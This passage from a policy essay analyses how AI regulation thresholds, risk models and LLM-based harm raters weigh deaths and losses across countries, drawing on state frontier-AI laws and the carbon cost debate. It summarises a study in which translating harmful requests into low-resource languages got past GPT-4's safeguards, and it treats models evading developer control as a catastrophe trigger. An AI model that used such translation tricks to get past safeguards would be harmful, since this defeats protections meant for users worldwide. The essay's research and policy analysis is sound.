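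The method attributes more deaths to each dollar lost where incomes are lower. OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* gives a mean VSL of about $1 million for low- and middle-income countries. If people there also spend a tenth of an extra dollar on health, the method counts one death for every $10 million lost, compared with one for every $85 million in the United States. The tenth is an American figure and may be too low for poorer people. In a Swedish study that Broughel and Viscusi cite, the poorest fifth spent 20% of extra income on health and the richest fifth 14%. Counting deaths this way gives a poorer person's dollar more weight. If VSL is proportional to income and the health share is the same everywhere, the weight doubles whenever income halves, as it does with an elasticity of marginal utility (η) of 1.

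Applying the institute's method to people in every country can reverse the argument against regulation. Suppose an AI rule costs American companies and their customers $1 billion and prevents $200 million in lost wages among workers in lower-income countries. In dollars, the rule has a net cost of $800 million. By the institute's method, it causes about 12 deaths in the United States and prevents 20 abroad. The method would count just as heavily against a rule that kept a cheap and useful medical AI out of those lower-income countries.

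## How harm thresholds and severity ratings compare countries

Legislators and AI developers can set a harm threshold, the level above which they treat a risk as catastrophic, without putting a dollar value on a death. But a threshold written in both deaths and dollars implicitly compares the two, and the same dollar loss can ruin far more people in a poor country than in a rich one.

### The definition three states share

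California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California came first with SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation. A risk is catastrophic under SB 53 if a frontier model could foreseeably contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

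- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The figures are the same in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls the California and New York definitions identical, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely follows both. The Illinois governor signed the act in July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

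None of the three definitions limits where the victims live. New York's law requires only the model to have a link to the state, by being developed, deployed or operating at least partly there. A death in Lagos therefore counts towards the threshold of 50 just as a death in Los Angeles does, whereas the regulatory assessments in Brussels and Sacramento do not give people abroad equal weight.

All three laws exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government, an exception that probably affects foreigners most. If the US armed forces used a frontier model in a lawful operation overseas, the deaths the model contributed to would not count.

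Foreign victims also count for less after an incident. Developers in California report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. That office and the attorney general may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The Illinois list is much the same, and neither includes foreign governments. New York's officials may send reports to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign governments. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects many governments to want incident reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death must tell an appropriate authority, possibly a foreign one, within 24 hours. But none of the three states requires developers to tell the victims' government about harm that has already happened.

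### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million per death, about 1.4 times the figure the US Department of Transportation uses for Americans and over seven times the OECD's global average. The laws count a serious injury the same as a death, so they also equate each serious injury with $20 million in lost property.

A casualty counts the same in every country, but property losses count for more where people are richer, because what they own has a higher market value. The table shows how many losses of different kinds it takes to reach $1 billion.

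| Loss | Value of each | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Homes where property is dear | $400,000 | 2,500 |
| Homes where property is cheap | $10,000 | 100,000 |
| Two months' income for people on $60,000 a year | $10,000 | 100,000 |
| Two months' income for people on $3,000 a year | $500 | 2,000,000 |

It takes 40 times as many of the cheaper homes to reach the same monetary loss, and the difference in the number of people affected is probably larger because poorer households tend to have more members. If 2.5 people lived in each expensive home and five in each cheap one, 6,250 people would lose their homes where housing is expensive and 500,000 where it is cheap.

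For physical disasters, the casualty figure makes up for some of this. A disaster reaches the damage limit before the casualty limit only if it does more than $20 million of damage for every person killed or seriously hurt. In a crowded city of cheap buildings, an attack that destroyed 100,000 homes would almost certainly kill or seriously hurt more than 50 people long before the damage reached $1 billion. The casualty figure doesn't help with theft and fraud, which can cause large losses without injuring anyone. Suppose an AI system, acting without supervision, stole $500 each from a million people who earn $3,000 a year. The loss would be $500 million, which is below the threshold. If it stole $10,000 each from 110,000 people who earn $60,000 a year, the loss would be $1.1 billion and the incident would qualify. Each victim loses two months' income in both cases, but the first theft, which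 doesn't qualify, has about nine times as many victims.

All three laws exclude falls in share values from property damage. Otherwise, losses from a single bad day on the stock market could exceed $1 billion. Richer people own most shares, so the exclusion also slightly reduces the property figure's bias towards them.

### Is a trigger a valuation?

A defender of these laws can reply that a trigger determines when to act and doesn't put a value on anything. Earlier drafts are good evidence for this. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 gives the threshold as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, New York's original bill set it at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. Those drafts imply $10 million per death. Legislators then halved the number of deaths but kept the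 dollar figure, which doubled the ratio. It's much more likely that they wanted to cover smaller disasters than that they had decided a life was worth twice as much.

The two figures also don't work as prices, because deaths and damage are counted separately. An incident with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage reaches neither limit. If each death were valued at $20 million, the total loss would be $1.7 billion and the incident would count as catastrophic.

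Under these laws, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois can fine one up to $3 million for repeat violations. Violations include failing to publish a safety framework, failing to report an incident and making a false statement. The caps stay the same however many people die, so no one pays $20 million for a death.

Ziosi explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. A rough threshold is good enough for deciding who has to write reports, but it doesn't justify quoting the $20 million as California's value of a life.

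The defence is weaker for the dollar threshold, which covers people's losses unevenly. Developers covered by the law must assess and report on catastrophic risks, and may ignore anything smaller. If large thefts from poor people rarely qualify, the reports will contain little about them, and officials who rely on those reports will see little reason to act. The threshold would then give some people's losses more attention than others', even if it doesn't assign those losses a value.

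Legislators could reduce the problem by adding a third trigger based on income, such as losses equal to a year's income for 17,000 people. That is about $1 billion where people earn $60,000, so little would change there, but only $51 million where they earn $3,000. Developers would have to report more incidents and would need rough income data for the places affected, which is a modest burden when the trigger only requires a report.

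### The same figures as a reason to stop a model

In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that the AI developer Anthropic had presented to members of Congress. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), the government could seek to block a model that posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Independent evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) describes these as the only risks that would let the government block a model.

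The figures match those in the state laws but have a different effect. In California, a risk below the threshold means less paperwork for the developer. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have no grounds to go to court over such a risk, even if it expected the model to kill 40 people next week. Tech Times UK cautions that the government might still have other legal powers.

Critics said the draft let technology companies decide on acceptable body counts and put a price on human life. The complaint about a price is the weaker one, for the reasons that apply to the state laws. The complaint about body counts is harder to answer, because a threshold for intervention does determine how much expected harm the government must tolerate. This also makes the dollar figure's bias toward richer victims more serious. An imminent cyberattack that would take $900 million from people in poor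 countries would not be enough to stop the model, but one that would take more money from fewer, richer people could be. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it.

Developers' safety frameworks have used much higher figures. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars as examples of a catastrophe. If "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, the ratio is $100 million per death, five times the one in the state laws, though the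 exact ratio means very little because these figures are orders of magnitude.

Neither company limited the definition to victims in particular countries, but harm to a small or poor economy can rarely reach the dollar figure. Most countries produce less than $200 billion a year. An attack that destroyed a full year's output in one of them would qualify only if it also killed or gravely injured thousands of people.

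Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and later versions of Anthropic's policy set thresholds based mainly on what a model can do. A typical test is whether the model could seriously help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Such thresholds don't require weighing deaths against dollars. The developer still chooses which scenarios to test, and a team that tests attacks on American power grids but not on African mobile-payment systems has decided whose losses to look for.

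### Risk models that report dollars

Some researchers go further and estimate how much damage an AI system would cause. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks. They broke each attack into steps and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm follows. With the harm in dollars, a model of this type comes down to:

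expected damage per year = attackers × attacks by each × chance of success × loss per successful attack

The defence of triggers doesn't apply to expected damage figures, which are sums meant to let people compare one risk with another or with the cost of a safeguard. Suppose a new AI system would make possible ten more successful attacks a year on American companies, at $2 million each, and 500 more on small businesses in lower-income countries, at $20,000 each. The expected damage is $20 million in the United States and $10 million elsewhere. A developer who can afford only one safeguard and compares losses in dollars will protect the American companies. If the victims in lower-income countries have a twentieth of the Americans' income and the developer compares losses as shares of income, the $10 million counts as $200 million, and the developer will protect the small businesses instead.

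Gaps in the data worsen the tilt toward rich countries. Insurers and police forces in rich countries collect figures on cybercrime, which a modeller can use to estimate the loss per attack. Where nobody records losses, the modeller has to borrow a figure from a richer country or leave the attacks out. Borrowing probably overstates the loss in dollars, though it may come closer to the loss in welfare. Leaving the attacks out gives their victims a weight of zero. A modeller can make this choice visible by reporting the expected number of victims in each group of countries next to the total in dollars, since the model has to estimate successful attacks anyway.

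Cyberattacks can also kill people, for instance when a hospital loses its records, so a modeller who wants one total in dollars may have to put a price on deaths.

### Safety tests in few languages

All three state laws require a frontier developer to list the languages its model supports, but none requires safety testing in those languages. A developer can therefore sell a model that supports forty languages after testing its safety in only one of them.

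Safeguards that work in English may fail in other languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several such languages, they got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 1% in English. Developers have improved their models a great deal since then, so that figure should not be applied to current ones. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that even widely used languages other than English got very little attention.

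For *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), government AI institutes from several countries tested two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The strength of the models' safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The institutes also used a language model to grade the answers, and its reliability compared with human reviewers varied by language.

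An invented example shows what a missing test does to a total. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users in English and 20 million in Kiswahili, and that one user in a hundred makes a dangerous request. The safeguards fail on 1% of those requests in English and 10% in Kiswahili:

English: 100 million × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10,000 failures

Kiswahili: 20 million × 0.01 × 0.10 = 20,000 failures

An evaluator who tests only English and counts only what the test covers will report 10,000 failures, a third of the total, because Kiswahili speakers are given no weight. An evaluator who assumes the English failure rate for everyone will include Kiswahili speakers but count only a tenth of the harm to them, and so will report 12,000.

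Who suffers from the missing test depends on the harm. If the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Kiswahili, the victims are mostly Kiswahili speakers. If it explains how to make a weapon, the victims could be anywhere, and an attacker who speaks only English can use a translation program. Developers who worry mainly about catastrophes in their own country therefore have a selfish reason to test weapons questions in many languages. They have no such reason to test medical advice, so an outside requirement to test it would do the most good.

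### AI models as raters of harm

Evaluators increasingly use language models to grade answers and rate the severity of harm. Barrett, Murray and colleagues used them to simulate experts in their cyber risk models. If a language model rates a death in one country as worse than a death in another, the assessment will weigh those deaths unequally, even though nobody chose that.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such weights by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, choose between pairs of outcomes. For example, one outcome might save some number of people from Nigeria from terminal illness, and the other might save a different number of Americans. Models often choose an option because of its position, so the researchers asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers.

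They then fitted a statistical model that gives every outcome a utility score, with higher scores for outcomes that GPT-4o chose more often. For each country, they drew a curve through the scores for different numbers of people saved:

U = a + b × ln(N)

Here N is the number of people saved, and a and b are fitted separately for each country. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of the numbers at which their scores are equal. If b is the same for both, the number of American lives that balances one Nigerian life is:

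n = e^((a for Nigeria − a for the US) ÷ b)

The paper's result for GPT-4o was roughly 20. Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians and Chinese followed Nigerians, and Americans came last, behind several European nationalities.

Because of the exponential, moderate changes in the scores change the ratio a lot. A gap of 3b between the two values of a gives a ratio of 20, while a gap of 0.7b gives a ratio of 2. The ranking of countries is therefore probably more reliable than the size of the ratios.

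A critic reran part of the experiment with the released code and changed the wording. In the original, each option mentions only the people who are saved. The critic added what happens to the others, so that choosing to save 600 people in one group meant that 500 in the other group died. The ratios shrank:

| Comparison, GPT-4o | Original wording, rerun | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Nigerian life | 12 | 2 |
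| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The critic argued that GPT-4o had treated the original question as a choice between two pieces of news. A Nigerian's recovery from malaria is simply good news, because malaria is common in Nigeria, but an American's recovery also suggests that something may be wrong, perhaps an outbreak. Someone who values both lives equally could therefore still prefer to hear about the Nigerian.

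Mazeika replied that the team had meant to compare the states of the world that each piece of news implied, and had added the words "who would otherwise die" to rule out differences in healthcare. Spelling out who dies changes those states, so the answers should change somewhat too. This is a fair defence of the method, but in making it Mazeika concedes much of the criticism, because the paper had described the results as morally concerning biases in the value GPT-4o places on lives, and a preference between pieces of news is not the same as such a bias. Mazeika also reported that the ratios came much closer to 1 when the models reasoned before answering.

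The original wording may be more relevant to rating harm, because a model that grades incident reports assesses events that have already happened and does not choose who lives. The reworded question is closer to the task of a model that helps allocate vaccines or rescue teams. The size of the distortion also matters. Many severity scales go up one level for each tenfold increase in harm, so a weight of 20 would move an incident up by 1.3 levels, and a weight of 2 by only 0.3.

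In late 2025, a blogger applied a similar method to newer models, mostly comparing groups by race, sex and immigration status. Grok 4 Fast valued people roughly equally across race and sex. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash valued most racial groups nearly equally but white people much less, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued all the racial groups differently. GPT-5 valued most kinds of immigrant two to three times as much as a native-born American, while DeepSeek V3.1 valued a native-born American more than four times as much as a skilled immigrant.

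Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" above every other group in the immigration comparison and "illegal aliens" second from the bottom, although the two phrases describe the same people. It seems to have responded to the tone of the words at least as much as to the people. This casts doubt on the other results and makes the ratios poor evidence of a settled view about whose life matters more. Sensitivity to wording is still a problem for anyone who uses such a model as a rater, because real incident reports contain loaded words too.

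All of these models now have successors, so evaluators need to test the one they use. They can take a set of incident reports, change only the country, and compare the ratings. The test is worth repeating with reasoning switched on and off, with neutral and loaded wording, and in the languages of the countries concerned. If a country's name changes the rating, evaluators can remove the name before grading and apply any intended weight afterwards. Removing the name can hide relevant information, though. The same power cut can be more dangerous in a country with few backup generators, so the incident report should then describe the generators.

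## Deciding whether people abroad count

An assessor first decides who has standing. In the United States, officials and economists have argued about this mostly in debates over the social cost of carbon, the estimated monetary value of the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The gas mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from a power station in Ohio does most of its damage outside the country. Whether officials count that damage can determine whether a rule limiting emissions appears to be worth its cost.

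### The American dispute over carbon

Circular A-4 is guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on how federal agencies should assess their rules. OMB issued the first version in September 2003, and it took effect for major proposed rules in January 2004 (Graham, *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis*). OMB told agencies to focus on costs and benefits to "citizens and residents of the United States" and to report effects abroad separately. This restricted the role of foreign effects but didn't forbid agencies to include them, as Cordes (2026) points out in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

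The carbon estimates then switched between global and domestic scope with each change of party in the White House. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) traces the history. The EPA began using a social cost of carbon after a federal court ruling in 2008. A working group under President Obama published global estimates in 2010. President Trump disbanded the group in 2017, and the EPA replaced its figures with domestic ones. President Biden brought back the group and the global figures in 2021, and the EPA raised them in 2023.

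| Estimate | Whose harm counts | Discount rate | Cost of a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2010 | Everyone's | 2.5% | $50 |
| First Trump term, 2019 | People in the US | 3% | $8 |
| First Trump term, 2019 | People in the US | 7% | $1 |
| Biden, 2021 | Everyone's | 2.5% | $89 |
| Biden, 2023 | Everyone's | 2.5% | $140 |
| Biden, 2023 | Everyone's | 1.5% | $380 |

The Obama and Biden figures are for emissions in 2030, and the dollars are from different years, so small differences mean little. Other accounts give the domestic range as $1 to $7.

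Standing explains only part of the fall to $1. Analysts also raised the discount rate, which is the percentage by which they mark down a future effect for each year of delay. At 3%, $100 of damage in 50 years counts as $23 today, and at 7% it counts as about $3. Blomquist, in *Advice on Guidance*, cites an estimate that the social cost of carbon rises about sevenfold when the scope widens from domestic to global. By that estimate, the $8 figure would have been about $56 if it had included people abroad. Raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% reduced the $8 to $1.

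A sevenfold difference also implies that Americans, who are 4% of the world's people, bear about 14% of the damage in dollars. A global figure gives everyone standing but not equal weight. Viscusi (2025), in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, notes that the EPA's 2022 analysis used the American value of a statistical life for deaths in the United States and adjusted that value for income in other countries.

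In November 2023 OMB replaced the 2003 circular. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) describes the changes. Agencies had to consider all relevant effects of a rule, which could include effects on American strategic interests and, in some cases, on foreigners living abroad. An agency that made a global total its main result also had to show the effects on Americans, unless it could not separate them with reasonable accuracy. The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024. Some of the economists who reviewed it heavily criticized its recommendation to weight dollars by income.

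The new circular applied for less than a year. The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), an executive order of 31 January, required OMB to revoke it and reinstate the old one. In May, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025), by Clark, the acting head of the office that reviews federal rules, set stricter limits on how agencies assess greenhouse gas emissions. Agencies should consider these emissions only as far as a statute plainly requires, and should then count only domestic effects unless the law demands an analysis of effects abroad. They should not put a money value on the harm, because Clark thought the uncertainties too great.

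By late 2026 this last instruction mattered more than the limit to domestic effects. In February the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and said the repeal would leave Americans up to $1 trillion better off over 25 years. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* reports that the EPA left out the economic cost of the emissions. The group's own model includes that cost and treats fuel savings differently. It shows a net loss of at least $700 billion from repealing the standards for cars and other light vehicles.

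In September the EPA repealed most of its carbon standards for power plants, and the repeal took effect in November. The EPA put the savings at $160 billion, according to *Environmental Protection Agency*, a review by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026) set a figure of $2.2 trillion against that saving in *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet*. They work for the Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group that is suing the EPA over the repeal.

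These totals now give no weight to an American or a Bangladeshi whose house floods, even though the American formally has standing.

### The case for counting only people at home

Governments act for the people who authorise and pay for them. Viscusi notes that American statutes often state their purpose as benefiting "the Nation", and argues that US policy should reflect the preferences of US citizens. In a comment on the 2023 draft, as summarised by Blomquist, the economist V. Kerry Smith adds that foreigners do not bear the costs of American policy. Smith thinks analysts who give foreigners standing without an agreement approved by Congress are taking over the policymaker's job.

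This is a good argument about whom a government should spend money on, but it works less well for harm. If a town pays for an incinerator, its council can reasonably choose the size that suits its own residents. But those residents have no right to give the council permission to ignore the smoke that drifts over the next town.

The argument also doesn't lead to the rule in the 2003 circular. That rule gives standing to foreign citizens who live in the United States, although they cannot vote in federal elections, and to small children, who neither vote nor pay much tax. Both groups live under the government's rules, and a foreigner who breathes American smoke or uses an American AI system lives under some of them too.

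Smith's worry about analysts is harder to dismiss, but it applies to those who count only Americans as well as those who count people abroad. An agency should follow the statute when Congress has said whose benefits matter. Otherwise, an analyst who counts only Americans has also made a choice about standing.

Defenders of national scope also argue that effects abroad are uncertain. Blomquist wants the main analysis to rest on the effects analysts know most about, which are direct effects on people within US borders. But uncertainty is a reason to report a wide range, and zero is usually outside any sensible range for the harm. Clark took the argument further, using uncertainty to remove the price of harm to Americans too.

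The domestic figure is not clearly more certain than the global one. Damage abroad reaches Americans through channels such as trade and migration, and an analyst who wants a true domestic figure has to estimate those effects. The Congressional Research Service reports that supporters of using a global figure see no clear line between domestic and global climate damage.

Some defenders of national scope would count effects on foreigners indirectly. If Americans would pay to prevent harm in other countries, Viscusi counts that willingness to pay as an American benefit. Cordes suggests that a dollar of benefit abroad may be worth less than a dollar to Americans, and would report a range with the full global total as its upper bound. Blomquist expects the value Americans place on benefits abroad to fall with distance and to depend on politics. He cites a survey in which people would pay twice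 as much to improve a nearby river basin as one further away, and he thinks Americans would value effects in Canada or Germany more than effects in Iran or North Korea.

That may well describe what Americans want. It still leaves the Iranian without standing, because the assessment counts an American's concern about the Iranian's death but not the Iranian's own loss. The weight would also drop whenever relations between the two governments got worse, although nothing had changed for the person at risk.

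### The case for counting everyone

People who emit carbon dioxide harm others who never agreed to it, many of whom live in countries that emit very little. Supporters of global scope think the calculation should include the people harmed.

A critic can accept this and still object to dealing with it in a cost-benefit total. Even if foreigners have full standing, a policy that kills some of them can pass a cost-benefit test if the gains at home are large enough. If the wrong lies in harming people without their consent, the remedy would seem to be a limit on the harm or compensation for it. The objection is fair, but officials need to estimate the harm before they can set a limit or work out compensation, and giving foreigners standing ensures that they do.

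The main self-interested argument for counting people abroad is reciprocity. Suppose the world consists of seven equal blocs, and each tonne of carbon dioxide does $8 of harm to every bloc, or $56 in total. Cutting a tonne costs $20. A bloc that cuts a tonne alone pays $20 to avoid $8 of harm to itself, so it loses $12. If each of the seven cuts a tonne, each pays $20 and avoids $56 of harm, so each gains $36. Every bloc therefore does better if they all count the global harm than if each counts only its own.

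Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023), in *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, make this argument for climate change and pandemics. An efficient use of the world's resources, they write, requires all countries to consider global costs and benefits. The weakness is in the word "all". A single country needs to know how much the others will do because of what it does:

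gain to the country = harm to itself per tonne × (1 + r) − cost per tonne

Here r is the number of tonnes that other countries cut in response to each tonne the first country cuts. If each tonne does the country $8 of harm and costs $20 to cut, the country gains when r is above 1.5. For its own interests alone to justify the full $56, r would have to be 6. Blomquist doubts that anyone can estimate r well, since no world government enforces climate agreements and compliance is partly voluntary. He would describe the benefits of cooperation in words. The United States has also changed its policy three times since 2017, which gives other governments little reason to rely on it. Reciprocity can justify a figure above the domestic one, but seldom the full global figure.

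The moral argument for counting people abroad is that a death in Dhaka is as bad for the person who dies as a death in Denver. The usual reply is that people can have special duties without thinking anyone worth less, as when parents feed their own children first. A government that gave everyone in the world equal weight in every decision would have to send much of its health budget abroad, where the money would save more lives, and very few voters would accept that. In a comment that Blomquist cites, Art Fraas, John Graham and other economists object that an exclusive focus on global totals treats Americans as indifferent to where the effects fall.

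An assessor can write the disagreement as a single number, λ, the weight on a dollar abroad compared with a dollar at home:

total = effects at home + λ × effects abroad

National scope sets λ, the weight on people abroad, to zero, and global scope sets it to one. A government's special duties to its own people are a good reason to set λ below one, at least when it is deciding whom to help, but a poor reason to set it to zero. Parents may feed their own children first, but they may not endanger other people's children by driving carelessly.

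### Harming people and failing to help them

Most people think the duty not to harm strangers is stronger than the duty to help them. An assessor could apply this view by counting the losses that domestic companies cause abroad but not the benefits that foreigners fail to receive. This would answer the strongest objection to national scope without committing the government to helping the whole world.

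The assessor first needs a baseline, because the same event can look like a harm or a missed benefit depending on the comparison. For example, the EPA's repeal of its power plant standards adds emissions and harms people abroad if the baseline is a world in which the standards stay in force. If the baseline is a world that never had them, the repeal only removes a protection that the United States had chosen to give. An assessor who uses the second baseline could ignore foreigners both when a government adopts a rule and when it repeals one. A more sensible baseline is how people abroad would fare without the emissions. The emissions then count as a harm in both cases, and a rule that reduces them prevents harm.

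The same baseline works for AI products. When biased European recruitment software rejects women outside the EU, they are worse off than they would be without the software, so their losses count as harm.

Rules that delay or deny a service are more difficult to assess. Suppose a clinic in Kenya wants to buy a diagnostic system from an American developer, the developer wants to sell it, and an American rule holds up the sale for a year. This is closer to closing the road to a doctor already on the way than to withholding a benefit, such as funding for the clinic. Refusing to fund the clinic leaves it where it was, whereas the rule blocks a sale that both sides want. The government may have a good reason, such as the danger that someone will misuse the system, and the assessor should count the harm that the rule prevents. But an assessor who counts harm abroad should also count the clinic's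 loss, because it is an effect of the rule.

If the developer decides on its own not to offer the system in Kenya, the clinic's loss does not belong in an assessment of a rule, because no rule caused it.

### Showing both totals

Analysts who report both domestic and global totals can disagree about which should be the main result. Viscusi would use the domestic total and show the global one beside it when a problem is global. The 2023 circular let agencies use the global total and report the effects on Americans as a supplement. Cordes thought the circular's exception for domestic and foreign effects that are hard to separate would confuse agencies and make their analyses inconsistent. Blomquist feared that an agency could use the exception to include every global effect in its main result.

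Two hypothetical AI rules show what a reader can learn from separate figures. One would require developers to protect their models against theft and misuse. The other would delay the release of a medical AI system for further tests. All amounts are in millions of dollars and are not weighted for income.

| | Security rule | Medical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to companies at home | −400 | −50 |
| Harm prevented at home | +250 | +100 |
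| Harm prevented abroad | +600 | +30 |
| Services lost abroad | −200 | −300 |
| **Total at home** | **−150** | **+50** |
| **Global total** | **+250** | **−220** |
| **Total at home plus harm prevented abroad** | **+450** | **+80** |

The security rule passes only if people abroad count, and the medical delay passes only if they don't. In both cases, counting harm abroad but not lost services gives a higher total than either national or global scope. This favours regulation more than either scope does, because it includes what foreigners gain from a rule and omits what they lose.

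When the domestic and global totals have the same sign, readers don't have to settle who has standing to know whether the rule passes. When the signs differ, the assessor can report the λ at which the result changes. The security rule passes if a dollar abroad counts for more than 37.5 cents at home:

−150 + λ × (600 − 200) = 0, so λ = 0.375

The medical delay fails if a dollar abroad counts for more than about 19 cents. Someone who thinks a government may favour its own people by at most two to one would accept the security rule and reject the delay, a conclusion they could not have reached from either total alone.

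Reporting one total with people abroad and one without leaves open which should guide the decision. A legal test may need a single figure, and many readers will remember only the first number they see. An assessor can at least name the statute or judgement that led them to put one total first.

### How far the climate argument applies to AI

AI most closely resembles carbon dioxide when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. Winter and colleagues point out that such a release may be irreversible and may lead to misuse. Once copies exist in many countries, no government can shield its people from the risk, just as none can keep carbon dioxide out of its air. If the risk were the same for everyone on Earth, an American assessment limited to domestic effects would leave out 96% of the people exposed.

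Winter and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI sent OMB comments on the draft of the new circular in June 2023. They welcomed its global scope and asked OMB to make clear that agencies must consider possible catastrophes and threats to human existence, even very unlikely ones. They also wanted any rule that might raise or lower such risks to count as significant enough for review, however small its expected cost. For AI, this second change would matter as much as the global scope, because a cheap rule about publishing model weights might otherwise never get a full assessment.

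They described the draft as encouraging a "geographical discount rate of zero", meaning that distance alone would not reduce the value of an effect. That goes too far, because the draft let agencies include effects on foreigners abroad in the main total only under certain conditions, and even a global total can include deaths in poorer countries at a lower value than deaths in richer ones.

Unlike carbon dioxide, AI has no standard unit of harm. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so one price could serve every American rule for years. But a hiring system sold only in Ohio harms people in Ohio, while a model that helps someone make a biological weapon could kill people anywhere. Assessors therefore have to work out the share of harm that falls abroad for each kind of system. This takes more work, but for many products the effects at home and abroad are easier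 to separate than they are for climate damage.

Counting people abroad also has a less predictable effect on assessments of AI rules than on carbon prices. A carbon price that counts damage worldwide almost always favours stricter limits, because it includes more of the damage. An AI rule can both protect people abroad and deprive them of something useful, as the medical delay does. Neither supporters nor opponents of strict AI rules can therefore assume that counting people abroad will help their case.

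Alternatives from other countries reduce both effects. If the Kenyan clinic can use a Chinese system that is nearly as good as the American one, it loses only the difference in quality. If an attacker can use the same Chinese system, the American rule prevents less harm. Assessors should apply this correction to both lost services and prevented harm, because assuming that clinics will switch but attackers won't makes the rule look better than it is.

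The location of developers also matters more for AI than the location of emitters does for climate. Every country has people who emit carbon dioxide and people harmed by it, but only a few countries have companies that build the most capable AI models. Those countries bear much of the cost of strict rules, while much of the protection goes to people elsewhere, so counting only domestic effects makes strict rules look too expensive. In other countries, most of the direct cost falls on foreign companies. Counting only domestic effects leaves that cost out, except where the companies raise prices or withdraw their products, so strict rules look too cheap. Two governments could therefore follow the same guidance, assess the same rule and reach opposite conclusions.

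Few countries have leading developers, so an agreement on AI safety needs fewer governments than one on carbon, and each can watch what the others do. This makes reciprocity easier. But r can also be negative. If one country's developers slow down and a rival's speed up to overtake them, the first country may gain less safety than its slowdown would otherwise bring, or none. The models of AI races between states show why a government might expect this.

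Reciprocity also gives a government much more reason to count people in some countries than in others. The United States can offer China restraint and ask for the same in return. Chad has no frontier developer to restrain, so it has far less to offer, though it could share incident reports or set conditions on the sale of AI products. Someone who counts foreigners only because their governments might reciprocate would give people in Chad almost no weight. The case for counting them has to rest on the harm they may suffer and their equal moral worth.

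American agencies can already report effects on people abroad. The May 2025 memorandum covers only greenhouse gases, so a major federal rule on AI would come under the reinstated 2003 circular. Under that circular, an agency has to focus on people in the United States, but it can list harm prevented abroad and services lost abroad as separate lines next to the domestic total.

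## Pricing deaths in rich and poor countries

An assessor who counts people abroad and wants a total in money has to decide whether to value a death in a poor country the same as a death in a rich one. In the 1990s, economists working for the United Nations' climate panel chose very unequal values, and several governments refused to accept the result.

### The 1995 dispute

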